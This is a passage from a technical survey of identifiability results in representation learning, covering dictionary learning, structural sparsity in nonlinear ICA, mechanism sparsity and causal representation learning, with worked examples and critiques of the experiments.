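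*Global Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionary Learning via L1 and Volume Minimization* (Sun and Huang, 2025) treats the overcomplete case with a similar objective, but its scattering condition is too strong to cover realistic codes. The condition requires that, after rescaling, both (1, 1, 0, …, 0) and (1, −1, 0, …, 0) can be written as sums of the samples' codes, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. Reaching the first point requires the coefficients of atoms 1 and 2 to have the same sign in every sample that uses both atoms, while reaching the second requires them to have opposite signs. Both are possible only if no sample uses the two atoms together. The same holds for every pair of atoms, so the condition allows only 1-sparse codes. A condition tied to one particular dictionary might avoid this problem.

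In their experiment, they generated 200 samples from 20 random atoms in 10 dimensions, with five atoms active in each sample. There are 15,504 possible supports, so the data covered at most 1.3 per cent of them. Over several runs, their algorithm still recovered the atoms with a total squared error of about 10⁻⁸. Recovery can therefore succeed with far less coverage than the combinatorial theorems require when the data are noiseless, the supports are random and the strengths are symmetric.

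## Nonlinear mixing: when each factor influences few observations

Structural sparsity, which restricts which observed variables each factor affects, requires neither the linear mixing nor the sparse codes of the dictionary theorems.

### The table of influences

When the mixing function x = f(z) is nonlinear, the effect of changing one factor depends on the current values of all of them. The Jacobian J_f(z) is the matrix of these local effects. Its entry in row i and column j is ∂xᵢ/∂zⱼ, the rate at which observed variable i changes when factor j changes and the others stay fixed. Suppose three factors take values between 0 and 1, and

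x₁ = z₁ + z₂²,  x₂ = z₂ + z₃²,  x₃ = z₃ + z₁².

The Jacobian is then:

| | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 2z₂ | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 2z₃ |
| x₃ | 2z₁ | 0 | 1 |

Its support, F, contains every position where the entry is non-zero for at least one value of z. The position of 2z₂ is included even though that entry is zero at z₂ = 0. F therefore shows which factors can influence which observed variables. If Fᵢ is the set of factors in row i, then F₁ = {1, 2}, F₂ = {2, 3} and F₃ = {1, 3}, so F contains six of the nine positions.

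Structural sparsity means that for every factor k there is a set Cₖ of observed variables that have only this factor in common:

⋂ Fᵢ = {k}, taken over all i in Cₖ.

The example satisfies this condition because only factor 1 influences both x₁ and x₃, only factor 2 influences both x₁ and x₂, and only factor 3 influences both x₂ and x₃. Each pair of observed variables therefore isolates one factor, even though every observed variable depends on two.

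Now suppose the rows are {1, 2}, {1, 2} and {3}. Factors 1 and 2 always appear together, so any intersection that contains one also contains the other. The rotation from the first section, which turns two independent factors into a different independent pair, leaves this table unchanged, so we can't tell which pair is the true one by counting the table's entries.

Equivalently, no factor's set of affected variables may lie inside another factor's set. If one factor affects every observed variable, as overall brightness might in a photograph, its set contains all the others, so the condition fails for every other factor.

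### The theorem and its four assumptions

Zheng and colleagues consider independent factors and equally many observed variables. A learned model x = f̂(y), also with independent features, reproduces the distribution of the data. Let F̂ be the support of its Jacobian, and let T(z) be the matrix of derivatives ∂zⱼ/∂yₖ, which describes how the true factors depend on the learned features. By the chain rule,

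J_f̂(y) = J_f(z) T(z).

For any set S of positions, let V(S) be the space of vectors that are zero outside S. The theorem makes four assumptions:

1. **Smooth, invertible mixing.** The function f has an inverse, and both are smooth.
2. **Varied effects without systematic cancellation.** For each observed variable i, there are |Fᵢ| points z⁽ˡ⁾ at which the rows J_f(z⁽ˡ⁾)ᵢ span V(Fᵢ). There is also a constant matrix T, with the same support as T(z), such that J_f(z⁽ˡ⁾)ᵢT lies in V(F̂ᵢ) at each of these points.
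3. **A learned table no denser than the true one.** |F̂| ≤ |F|.
4. **Structural sparsity.** Every factor k has a set Cₖ as defined above.

Under these assumptions, each learned feature is an invertible function of exactly one true factor. If the mixing also preserves volume and the factors are Gaussian, a corollary shows that this function is linear.

The first and fourth assumptions are about the world, the third is about the estimator, and the second is about both. The first half of the second assumption requires the mixing function to be nonlinear, because a linear function has the same Jacobian everywhere, so the values a given row takes at different points can't span a space of two or more dimensions. The second half limits how a learned solution may differ from the truth.

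### Why mixing the factors tends to add entries

The proof compares the learned table with the true one:

1. If factor j influences xᵢ, then xᵢ must depend on every learned feature that factor j depends on. Assumption 2 prevents these effects from cancelling.
2. Since T(z) is invertible, one can pair each factor with a different learned feature on which it depends.
3. The learned table therefore contains every entry of the true table, with the columns reordered to match this pairing. Assumption 3 leaves no room for additional entries, so the two tables are the same apart from the order of their columns.
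4. Suppose factor j also depends on the feature paired with another factor, k. By structural sparsity, some variable xᵢ depends on factor j and not on factor k. Step 1 then makes xᵢ depend on factor k's feature, which contradicts step 3. Each factor therefore depends only on its own feature.

In the three-variable example, rotating factors 1 and 2 into a new pair makes x₂ and x₃ depend on all three features. This increases the table from six entries to eight, so the third assumption excludes the rotation.

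The second assumption matters more than this example suggests. Zheng and colleagues present it as a technical condition that excludes special parameter values and almost always holds with enough data. But the Darmois construction from the first section, which turns any data into independent features by taking percentile ranks one variable at a time, has as many entries in its table as the true features have in theirs. Its first feature determines x₁, its first two determine x₂, and all three determine x₃, which makes 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 entries.

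Only the second half of assumption 2 therefore excludes the Darmois features here; independence, structural sparsity and a minimal count do not. T(z) varies from point to point so that it cancels the effect of y₂ on x₁ everywhere, which no constant matrix with the same support can do. The theorem is still valid, but this assumption restricts the alternative solutions, and nobody can check it for all of them. The early dictionary theorem of Aharon and colleagues had the same weakness.

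Zheng and colleagues use a stricter sparsity condition for linear Gaussian factors. For any group of two or more factors, the number of variables the group affects, minus the rank of the table of overlapping influences, must exceed the number of variables that any single member affects. A linear version of the example fails this test. Factors 1 and 2 together affect three variables and overlap in one, which leaves two, and this does not exceed the two variables that each factor affects on its own.

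### More observations than factors, and partial sparsity

*Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (Zheng and Zhang, 2023) extends the theorem to data with more observed variables than factors. The mixing function must still give different outputs for different factor values, but its outputs no longer have to fill the whole space. The other conditions and most of the proof stay the same.

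Extra observed variables make structural sparsity more likely. Zheng and Zhang generated 50 random tables for each setting, with every entry equally likely to be zero or non-zero. The condition rarely held when the numbers of factors and observed variables were equal, but almost always held when there were enough extra observed variables. This is because the chance that one factor's set lies inside another's is (3/4)ᵐ with m observed variables, which shrinks as m grows. Ten factors form 90 ordered pairs, so the expected number of violations is about 5 with ten observed variables, 0.3 with 20 and 0.02 with 30.

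Adding observed variables also makes the Darmois features less sparse relative to the true factors. If each pair of factors in the earlier example influences two different variables, the true table has 12 entries. The Darmois features still need six entries for the first three variables, but the other three variables will generally depend on all three features, which brings the total to 15.

However, random tables are a favourable test because their entries are independent. A factor that affects a whole image also affects any pixels added to it, so increasing the resolution does not restore the condition.

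Even when the full condition fails, many factors may satisfy it individually. In a random ten-by-ten table, the intersections isolate about two thirds of the factors on average. Zheng and Zhang prove a partial guarantee for such cases, but it needs side information in the form of an observed variable u, such as the place where the data were collected. They divide the factors into a stable group and a group whose distribution changes with u. Structural sparsity only has to hold within the stable group, and factors in the changing group may affect every observation.

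If the changing group has d factors and u alters their distribution in sufficiently varied ways, d + 1 values of u are enough to separate the two groups. The theorem then recovers each stable factor individually and the changing factors as a block. It also recovers the changing factors individually if they are independent given u and u has 2d + 1 suitable values. With two changing factors out of ten, separating the groups takes three values and recovering the changing factors individually takes five, compared with 21 for standard results in which u affects every factor. The theorem could handle a factor that affects every observation, such as brightness, if its distribution differs between indoor and outdoor recordings, but not if its distribution is always the same.

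### What the experiments test

Zheng and colleagues generated 10,000 samples from independent Gaussian factors and used small neural networks to compute each observed variable from its assigned factors. They then trained an invertible network with an L1 penalty on its Jacobian, as a substitute for counting nonzero entries. They measured recovery with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the average correlation between true and learned factors after the best one-to-one matching. Over ten runs, the average MCC was highest for the structurally sparse data. It stayed stable as the number of factors grew, while the baseline's MCC fell.

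The baseline used data from a different, unstructured mixing function, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. The penalty was also applied to the learned unmixing function, which maps observations back to factors, while the theorem concerns the number of nonzero entries for the mixing function. These numbers can differ greatly. In the three-variable example, six of the nine entries are nonzero for the mixing function, but all nine are nonzero for its inverse.

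Zheng and Zhang tested the extension on 2,000 samples with twice as many observed variables as factors. Over 20 runs, MCC exceeded the baseline both when all factors met the condition and when half of them were dense but changed with u. The baseline data again came from an unstructured mixing function.

Both groups of researchers also trained models on drawings of triangles that vary in rotation, width, height and grey level. Changing one learned feature at a time altered the images in ways that resembled these four factors, which the researchers took as a sign that their conditions may be realistic. But structural sparsity appears to fail for these images. Any pixel that rotation can change lies inside the triangle at some rotations, where its value depends on the grey level. The same holds for width and height, so grey level affects every pixel that the other three factors affect. Either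 the models succeeded for some other reason, or the visual resemblance hides some mixing of the factors.

### Anchor features

*Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding* (Moran, Sridhar and colleagues, 2021) requires a stricter pattern of zeros but allows the factors to be correlated. Each factor must have at least two anchor features, which are observed variables that depend on that factor alone and through the same function. One anchor is enough to isolate its factor, so anchor features imply structural sparsity. Structural sparsity doesn't imply anchor features, since the three-variable example satisfies it without any.

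The proof finds the anchors from the covariances of the data. Suppose two Gaussian factors have variance 1 and correlation 0.6. Two anchors for factor 1, each equal to z₁ plus independent noise, have a covariance of 1. An anchor for factor 1 has a covariance of only 0.6 with an anchor for factor 2, equal to z₂ plus independent noise, and 0.8 with the mixed variable (z₁ + z₂)/2. The largest covariances therefore identify which variables are anchors for the same factor, so nobody has to know the anchors in advance. Each anchor is a noisy measurement of one factor, and these measurements determine the factors up to a separate invertible transformation of each.

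This argument needs two further assumptions. The first excludes mixed variables with very strong effects, such as 2z₁ + z₂, whose covariance of 2.6 with the anchor would exceed the anchor pair's. The second requires each factor's variance to be larger than its covariance with any other factor. Moran and colleagues give the example of news articles in which sport and politics always appear together. Covariances could not then distinguish the anchor words for the two topics.

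A sparse variational autoencoder is used to fit the model. It learns a weight for every pair of a factor and an observed variable, and a prior pushes most of these weights towards zero. In one test, two correlated factors produced seven observed variables, including 3z₁², 6 sin z₂ and 7z₁z₂. The sparse model matched the true factors better than an ordinary variational autoencoder at every correlation tested from 0 to 0.8, with 25 data sets at each correlation, although its performance declined above 0.4. No two anchors in this test had exactly the same function (two of them were z₁ and 2z₁), so the method can work somewhat outside the theorem's conditions.

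The true factors are unknown in real data, so Moran and colleagues judged the model by its predictions and by whether its factors looked meaningful. For gene measurements from 3,005 mouse brain cells, the learned factors predicted cell type with 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 94 per cent for the ordinary autoencoder. The ordinary autoencoder scored almost as well without an identifiability guarantee, so high accuracy is weak evidence that either model found the biological factors.

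### Strong influences instead of exact zeros

A gene or pixel may respond slightly to every factor, and then the Jacobian has no exact zeros. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (Nguyen and Fu, 2025) replaces the requirement of exact zeros with a geometric condition, and it doesn't require independent factors either.

They treat each row of the Jacobian as a point whose coordinates are the effects of the factors on one observed variable. At every z, these points must lie in an L1 ball, which may be stretched along its axes, and the smallest convex shape around them must contain the largest ellipse that fits inside the ball. With two factors and no stretching, the ball is the diamond |g₁| + |g₂| ≤ 1 and the ellipse is a circle of radius 0.71. The boundary of the convex shape may touch this circle only where the diamond's sides do.

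Eight variables with the effects (±0.9, ±0.1) and (±0.1, ±0.9) satisfy the condition, even though every variable responds to both factors. If all the effects were (±0.5, ±0.5), the points would form a square that doesn't contain the circle. So the condition requires some variables to respond mainly to one factor.

Among models that reconstruct the data exactly, the method looks for the one with the largest average log det(JᵀJ), a measure of the Jacobian's volume, while limiting the L1 norm of each row. When the effects are sparse, a solution that mixes the factors scores lower because its rows need a larger L1 norm to reach the same volume. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees turns the row (0.9, 0.1) into (0.71, −0.57), which raises its L1 norm from 1 to 1.27. Shrinking the Jacobian to bring the norm back to 1 leaves 62 per cent of the volume. If the effects were (±0.5, ±0.5), the same rotation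 would reduce the L1 norm, and the mixed solution would score higher.

As stated, the condition requires at least twice as many observed variables as factors, because each factor must strongly raise one variable and strongly lower another. The sign requirement is less restrictive than it looks, because adding a negated copy of every variable would satisfy it without changing which solution is best.

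Nguyen and Fu compared their method with an autoencoder that penalises the L1 norm of its Jacobian. On random neural-network mixtures with five factors and 60 observed variables, the average MCC over ten trials was 0.93 for their method, 0.76 for the L1-penalised autoencoder and 0.66 for an unregularised autoencoder. The advantage depended on having many observed variables. With three factors and 40 observed variables, the share of variance explained (R²) was 0.90 for their method and 0.80 for the L1-penalised autoencoder. With only five observed variables, it was 0.64 for their method and 0.78 for the L1-penalised autoencoder.

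Nguyen and Fu also simulated 20,000 cells in which five regulators control 178 genes, using a network of known regulator–gene links in mice with additional weak links. MCC was close to 1 for their method, 0.66 for the sparse method and 0.57 without regularisation. These results show that exact zeros aren't necessary, but the test conditions were favourable. In the random mixtures, half the variables responded almost entirely to one factor. Nguyen and Fu also tuned all the methods on separate data with known factors, which researchers don't have in real applications.

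### The choice of coordinates

Structural sparsity also depends on how one records the observations. Suppose an instrument in the three-variable example records (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2 instead of x₁ and x₂. This rotation loses no information, but the rows of the table become {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 3} and {1, 3}, and no intersection isolates any factor. The table for the true factors now has eight entries, while the table for the Darmois features still has only six. A search for the sparsest table would therefore select the Darmois features over the true factors.

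The dictionary theorems don't depend on how the data are rotated. A rotation R changes y = Aa into Ry = (RA)a, which leaves the codes and the linear dependences among the atoms unchanged. Nguyen and Fu's condition does depend on rotation, because rotating the observations preserves the volume of the Jacobian but changes the L1 norms of its rows.

These results therefore apply best when each coordinate has its own meaning, as in gene measurements. Moran and colleagues point out that a given coordinate refers to the same gene in every sample, and each gene plausibly takes part in only a few processes. But Nguyen and Fu note that some regulators influence many genes. Researchers can also destroy this sparse structure if they first compress the data with principal component analysis, because each component combines many genes.

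The sparsity condition is harder to apply to pixels. Although pixels are physically distinct, Moran and colleagues exclude images from their model because a pixel has no consistent meaning from one image to the next. If an object can appear anywhere, its colour can affect every pixel, so the colour's support includes them all, even if the object covers only a small part of any one image. The colours of two such objects therefore have identical columns in the table. This is less of a problem for centred and aligned images, such as handwritten digits.

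Some network activations have no preferred axes. The layers of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, read from and write to a shared vector called the residual stream through learned matrices. Apart from some details of normalisation, one can rotate this vector and adjust the matrices to compensate without changing the model's output. Whether a factor affects few of the vector's coordinates is therefore an arbitrary result of training that doesn't affect what the network computes. For such activations, sparse codes are a more sensible assumption than a sparse Jacobian. The axes do matter for neurons that follow a ReLU, because the ReLU acts on each coordinate separately.

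Zheng and colleagues defend structural sparsity as a form of simplicity, and cite evidence that interactions in ecological and gene-regulatory networks are often sparse. They also describe cases where it fails, such as when several microphones stand close together in a safari park and each picks up almost every animal. Zheng and Zhang reply that researchers can sometimes choose their observations to suit the condition, and spreading out the microphones might work. But that requires some knowledge of which sources each measurement will pick up, which is hard to get when the factors are unknown.

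The theorem requires |F̂| ≤ |F|, and |F| is unknown. If the true mixing function is among the candidates, choosing the sparsest model that fits the data exactly will satisfy this inequality. But a sparse learned model doesn't show that the true mixing function is sparse. With ten factors and ten observed variables, the Darmois construction produces a triangular Jacobian with at most 55 nonzero entries out of 100, whatever smooth process generated the data, so a learned Jacobian can have 45 zeros even when the true one has none.

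## Sparse changes, interventions and tasks in causal representation learning

Recoding the observations can hide a sparse Jacobian, but it doesn't affect how the latent factors change or which of them influence each other. Causal representation learning uses this kind of structure to try to recover the latent variables and the causal relations among them, which researchers usually draw as a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect. In a video of a robot kicking a ball, for example, the latent variables are the positions of the objects, and one arrow runs from the robot to the ball. These factors are dependent, because a ball that the robot keeps kicking tends to be near it. A method that looks for independent features would therefore give the wrong answer even if the mixing were linear.

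### Removing a linear mixture

Most proofs in this area have two stages. The first shows that the learned features are a linear mixture of the true factors, ẑ = Lz with L invertible. The second uses sparsity to show that L can only reorder and rescale the factors.

Prediction tasks give the simplest example. Suppose each task's label is a weighted sum of m factors z, and m of the tasks have linearly independent weights, which form the rows of a matrix W. A learned representation ẑ that predicts these labels perfectly with weights Ŵ satisfies Ŵẑ = Wz, so z = W⁻¹Ŵẑ. If the factors vary in all m directions, Ŵ must be invertible too, which completes the first stage.

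With two factors, this leaves the mixed representation (z₁ + z₂, z₁ − z₂) as a rival to (z₁, z₂), since each can predict whatever the other can. But they need different numbers of non-zero weights:

| Task | Weights on z₁, z₂ | Weights on z₁ + z₂, z₁ − z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 1 | 2 |
| z₂ | 1 | 2 |
| z₁ + z₂ | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 5 |

Sparsity selects the true factors over this mixed representation. However, if the only tasks are z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂, the true factors need four weights and the mixed ones need two, so the same criterion selects the wrong representation. The guarantee therefore depends on which tasks the researcher has.

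Even the three tasks in the table aren't quite enough to identify the factors. The representation (z₁, z₁ + z₂) also needs four weights, one each for the first and third tasks and two for the second. This tie depends on the third task weighting both factors equally. For labels such as 2z₁ + z₂ or z₁ − 3z₂, this representation needs two weights and loses its advantage.

The general argument is the same as for structural sparsity, with tasks in place of observed variables. If the weights vary freely from task to task, contributions cancel only by coincidence, so each task needs every learned feature its factors depend on. Mixing the factors therefore increases the total number of nonzero weights if, for every pair of factors, some tasks use the first without the second and others the second without the first. As in the earlier example with three observed variables, no task has to depend on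 only one factor.

### The multi-task theorem

Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2023), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, turn this argument into a theorem about a bi-level optimisation problem, in which one minimisation contains another:

minimise over f̂: E[−log p(y; Ŵ f̂(x))],

where, for each task, Ŵ minimises E[−log p(y; W̃ f̂(x))] over all W̃ with ‖W̃‖₂,₀ ≤ ‖W‖₂,₀.

Here f̂ computes the learned features, W contains the task's true weights, and ‖W‖₂,₀ is the number of features with a non-zero weight. The inner problem fits a predictor for each task using no more features than the true predictor. The outer problem chooses the representation with which these predictors perform best.

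The theorem assumes infinitely many tasks and unlimited data for each. Besides the conditions for the linear stage, it requires the overlap condition just described and weights that vary among tasks that use the same factors. Under these conditions, each learned feature is a constant times one true factor. The factors can depend on each other in almost any way. The mixing function doesn't have to be invertible, so an image may contain details unrelated to the factors, as long as the image determines the factors.

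Counting features makes the problem intractable, so the practical version adds a penalty λ‖W̃‖₂,₁, the sum of the lengths of the columns of W̃. The features also need a fixed scale. Otherwise, multiplying them by ten and dividing the weights by ten would reduce the penalty without changing any prediction.

Lachapelle, Deleu and their co-authors tested this version on 3D Shapes, a set of computer-drawn images with known factors, using random sparse combinations of the factors as labels. One comparison method used a penalty that doesn't favour zeros, then applied linear ICA to its features. Strong correlations between the factors greatly reduced this method's MCC, while the sparse method still scored highly at suitable values of λ. Both methods recovered the factors up to a linear map except when λ was very large, so the difference came from the second stage.

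### Interventions on several factors at once

An experimenter who can intervene on the system doesn't need labels. In *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions*, Bing, Ninad and colleagues (2023) consider data from several environments. In each one, an intervention holds some latent variables constant. The learner knows which environment each data point came from but not which variables the intervention fixed.

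They illustrate the idea with three variables:

Z₁ = η₁,  Z₂ = Z₁ + η₂,  Z₃ = Z₁ + Z₂ + η₃,

where the η terms are independent noise. One environment fixes Z₁ and Z₂, another fixes Z₁ and Z₃, and a third fixes Z₂ and Z₃. Only one true variable varies in each environment, which gives a total of three. If each learned feature combines all three variables, every feature varies in every environment, and the total is nine.

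The proof uses the same argument as for tasks, with the variables that vary in an environment in place of the factors that a task uses. The variables can't cancel each other out because each has its own noise. The result holds for any causal graph among the variables, linear or not, but it assumes linear mixing. For any two variables, some environment must fix the first and leave the second free. If interventions always fix Z₁ and Z₂ together, the data can't separate them.

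Fixing several variables at once can reduce the number of environments needed for d variables to 2⌈log₂ d⌉. One can number the variables in binary and use two environments for each digit, one that fixes the variables with a 0 in that place and one that fixes those with a 1. For 30 variables, this takes ten environments, compared with 30 if each intervention has a single target. Seven would also be enough, although Bing and colleagues describe 2⌈log₂ d⌉ as the minimum. There are 35 ways to choose three environments out of seven, so each variable can stay fixed in its own set of three, and none of these sets contains another.

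In simulations with three to 30 variables, the MCC was close to 1. It was 0.96 and 0.97 for two nonlinear causal models with six variables. But these tests were an easy case, because each environment fixed all the variables except one. The observations then vary along a single line, whose direction shows how the remaining variable enters the mixture. Less favourable patterns of interventions remain untested.

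### Mechanism sparsity

Time provides a third source of variation. Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, assume that each latent factor depends on only a few past factors and on a few recorded actions. The observation at time t is xᵗ = f(zᵗ) plus noise, with a smooth and invertible mixing function f. Given the past, the factors are independent:

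p(zᵗ | past) = ∏ᵢ p(zᵢᵗ | the past factors and actions that influence factor i).

A table G records these influences. In their main example, the factors are the horizontal positions of a tree, a robot and a ball, and someone steers the robot by remote control. Each row shows what influences an object's next position:

| | Tree | Robot | Ball | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
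| Robot | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ball | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The tree influences the robot and the ball because they can bump into it, and the robot can influence the ball by kicking it. The learner must learn the factors and the table together from the images and actions alone.

In the first stage, the expected next state must vary in every direction as the past and the actions vary. For a broad family of distributions, the learned features then match the true ones up to a linear map, though in some cases only after a fixed transformation of each factor. If the noise in every factor is Gaussian with variance 1, no transformation is needed, and the learned features differ from the true ones only by a rotation R, possibly with a reflection.

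The second stage compares the learned dynamics with the true ones. Let J be the matrix of rates at which the expected next factors change with the current ones. If z = Rẑ, the corresponding matrix for the learned features is RᵀJR, and an action with effect v on the true factors has effect Rᵀv on the learned ones. Rotating the robot's and the ball's positions by 45 degrees therefore gives two features that each respond to the action and depend on the past values of both. This rotation increases the number of entries in the table above from seven to nine.

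The theorem has three further requirements:

- **Varied dynamics.** The values of J at different states must span all matrices that have zeros wherever the table does. The effects of each action must also vary in as many directions as the action has targets.
- **A sparse learned table.** It can't have more entries than the true one.
- **The graphical criterion.** For every factor p, some combination of parent sets Pa, child sets Ch and action targets Chᵃ must have only p in common:

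(⋂ Paᵢ) ∩ (⋂ Chⱼ) ∩ (⋂ Chᵃₗ) = {p}.

The parents of a factor are the past factors that influence it, and its children are the factors it influences. The example satisfies the criterion. The tree's only parent is itself, and the ball's only child is itself. The robot's parents are the tree and the robot, and its children are the robot and the ball, so only the robot is in both sets. More generally, the criterion holds if every factor depends on its own past and no two factors influence each other. Actions can also satisfy it without relying on dependencies over time, if their sets of targets overlap in the right way.

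Linear dynamics show why the first requirement is necessary. Suppose each of two factors keeps half of its own value and adds 0.3 times the other's, plus noise:

z₁ → 0.5z₁ + 0.3z₂,  z₂ → 0.3z₁ + 0.5z₂.

This table has four entries, but a table for the sum and difference of the factors has only two, because the expected sum is 0.8 times the old sum and the expected difference is 0.2 times the old difference. Sparsity would therefore select the wrong features, as it did when the only tasks were z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2026) constructs competing features of this kind for linear dynamics whenever the matrix of influences is symmetric. The 2021 experiments also included simulations that violated one of the theorem's conditions. A sparsity penalty still improved MCC in most of them, but not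 when the dynamics over time weren't varied enough.

The 2026 version drops the assumption about the distribution family. Its first stage establishes only that a smooth invertible map relates the learned features to the true factors. Sparsity then has to remove nonlinear mixing as well, and the strongest result recovers each factor on a possibly distorted scale. Like the earlier version, it excludes causal effects within a single time step. That exclusion is reasonable if observations are frequent, but in a video with one frame per second, the kick and the ball's movement may fall within the same frame.

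### What partial disentanglement leaves mixed

Many systems fail the graphical criterion. For example, if the robot and the ball move in a plane, each has two coordinates, and both coordinates of an object usually have the same causes and effects. Nothing in the table then distinguishes the object's original axes from rotated ones.

Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien (2022), in *Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, therefore drop the criterion and work out which factors may stay mixed. After suitable reordering, true factor i doesn't depend on learned feature j if factor i has a parent, a child or an action that factor j lacks. In the example, the ball's past is a parent of the ball but not of the robot, and the robot's future is a child of the robot but not of the ball. The theorem therefore separates the two objects, but the two coordinates of each object may stay mixed. That is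 good enough for many purposes, but it would be wrong to name one of the learned features "horizontal position".

They tested this prediction on simulated sequences with 10 latent factors and 20 observed variables. A random neural network mixed the factors, and the true table allowed only partial separation. They trained a variational autoencoder from five random starting points, with and without a limit on the number of entries in the learned table, and measured recovery with two scores. R is the average correlation between the true factors and their best linear predictions from all the learned features. R_con uses only the features that, according to the theorem, may stay mixed with the factor being predicted.

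| First temporal table | R | R_con |
|---|---|---|
| No sparsity limit | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Sparsity limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without the limit, the model recovered almost all the information about the factors but mixed them in ways the theorem rules out. With the limit, it mixed them only in ways the theorem allows. The conditions were favourable, since the model had the right form and the limit equalled the true number of entries.

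### Sparse transitions in natural video

These results rely on simulations, which leaves open whether real factors change sparsely. Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, measured how the position and size of objects changed between frames in YouTube videos and recordings from a self-driving car dataset. In more than 300,000 transitions, most changes were small and a few were very large. They describe the distribution of a change Δ with a density proportional to

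exp(−λ|Δ|^α).

A Gaussian has α = 2, and smaller values give more small changes and more large jumps. The best fit was about 0.5. "Sparse" here refers to this shape, so a factor may change slightly in every frame.

Their theorem shows that, for any α below 2, the factors can be recovered up to order and sign from pairs of consecutive frames if the learned model reproduces the distribution of single frames and that of the changes between them. Suppose one factor changes by 1 and another stays the same. Rotating the two factors by 45 degrees gives two features that each change by about 0.71. For α = 0.5, the rotation raises the sum of |Δ|^α from 1 to 1.68, so the rotated change has a lower density. For α = 2, the sum is 1 in both cases, so the density doesn't rule out the rotation, which is the familiar Gaussian ambiguity.

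The measurements support the assumption about the shape but not the theorem's other conditions. The theorem assumes that the factors are independent and change independently, but Klindt and colleagues found complex dependences between them in the videos. For example, an object moving towards the camera usually changes in both position and apparent size. The theorem also requires the model to have exactly the right α and λ. Klindt and colleagues used α = 1 in their model because it simplified the calculations, even though 0.5 fitted the data better.

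### Observations that show only some factors

Sparsity can also come from partial observation, when each observation carries information about only some of the factors and that set changes from one observation to the next. For example, a camera may miss an object that stands behind another, and a different object may be hidden in the next picture. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) study such data in *A Sparsity Principle for Partially Observable Causal Representation Learning*. In their setting, the observations don't have to come in pairs or in any particular order.

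If a hidden factor contributes a constant value, one can set that value to zero, and the problem resembles dictionary learning with a complete dictionary. The paper proves two identifiability results, one for linear mixing with no parametric assumption about the causal model and one for piecewise linear mixing with Gaussian factors. For the piecewise linear case, an earlier workshop version proved recovery only up to a linear map and left the separation of individual factors as a conjecture.

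With several views of the same situation, the mixing can be more general. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, give the example of a patient whose X-ray, MRI scan and blood test each reveal part of their state of health. If each view is a smooth invertible function of its own factors, training encoders to agree across views recovers the block of factors that those views share. In one of their examples, two of six factors influence all four views, so every shared block that contains one also contains the other. The method recovers this pair but doesn't separate the two factors.

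### Combining sparse mixing with changing distributions

Structural sparsity restricts which observed variables each factor affects, but the results so far don't. *Synergy between Sufficient Changes and Sparse Mixing Procedure for Disentangled Representation Learning* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) combines such a restriction with data from several domains, such as images in different styles. The factors must be independent within each domain, and their distributions must differ between domains.

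Recovering n factors usually requires 2n + 1 domains. Li and colleagues show that fewer are enough when the mixing is sparse, meaning that some factors do not influence some observed variables. They choose two groups of observed variables and consider the factors that influence the first group but not the second. If there are s such factors, 2s + 1 domains with sufficiently varied distributions are enough to recover each of them. With ten factors and no more than three in any such set, seven domains are enough instead of the usual 21. If every factor influences every observed variable, 2n + 1 domains are still required.

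This helps when each assumption holds only in part. But the number of domains needed depends on the true pattern of mixing, which is unknown, so a researcher can't tell whether the theorem applies just by counting domains. The estimated mixing function must also have the fewest possible links.

### Sparse shifts between paired texts

If the superposition hypothesis is right, no invertible linear map can recover all of a language model's concepts. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by working with differences between texts. For example, two descriptions of a pair of glasses might differ only in colour and material.

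If the activation is a linear function of the concepts, z = Ac, the difference between two activations is

z̃ − z = A(c̃ − c).

Taking the difference within each pair removes the concepts that never vary within a pair and leaves a linear mixture of those that do. The columns of the mixing matrix A for the remaining concepts can be linearly independent even when the full set of columns is not. The sparse shift autoencoder learns to reconstruct the differences from a code with as few non-zero entries as possible.

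The proof uses the same two stages as the multi-task theorem. The first stage requires the differences to span all the varying concepts, which gives recovery up to a linear map. The second requires that, for any two concepts, some pairs of texts change the first without the second. This still allows each concept to change in almost every pair, and changes in different concepts to be correlated. The learned code then gives the changes in the individual concepts, up to order and scale, and each column of the decoder is a direction that changes one concept.

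Joshi and colleagues tested the method on the last layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model. They compared it with Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders trained on a large general dataset, and with linear probes, which learn from concept labels. The MCC scores were:

| Texts | Shift autoencoder | Gemma Scope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
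| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthful answers | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The advantage was largest for correlated concepts in simple constructed texts. Sparse autoencoders trained from scratch scored even lower than Gemma Scope on these texts, between 0.50 and 0.55, so Gemma Scope's more general training data don't explain the gap. The advantage was much smaller on the realistic datasets, and for refusal it was well within the variation between runs.

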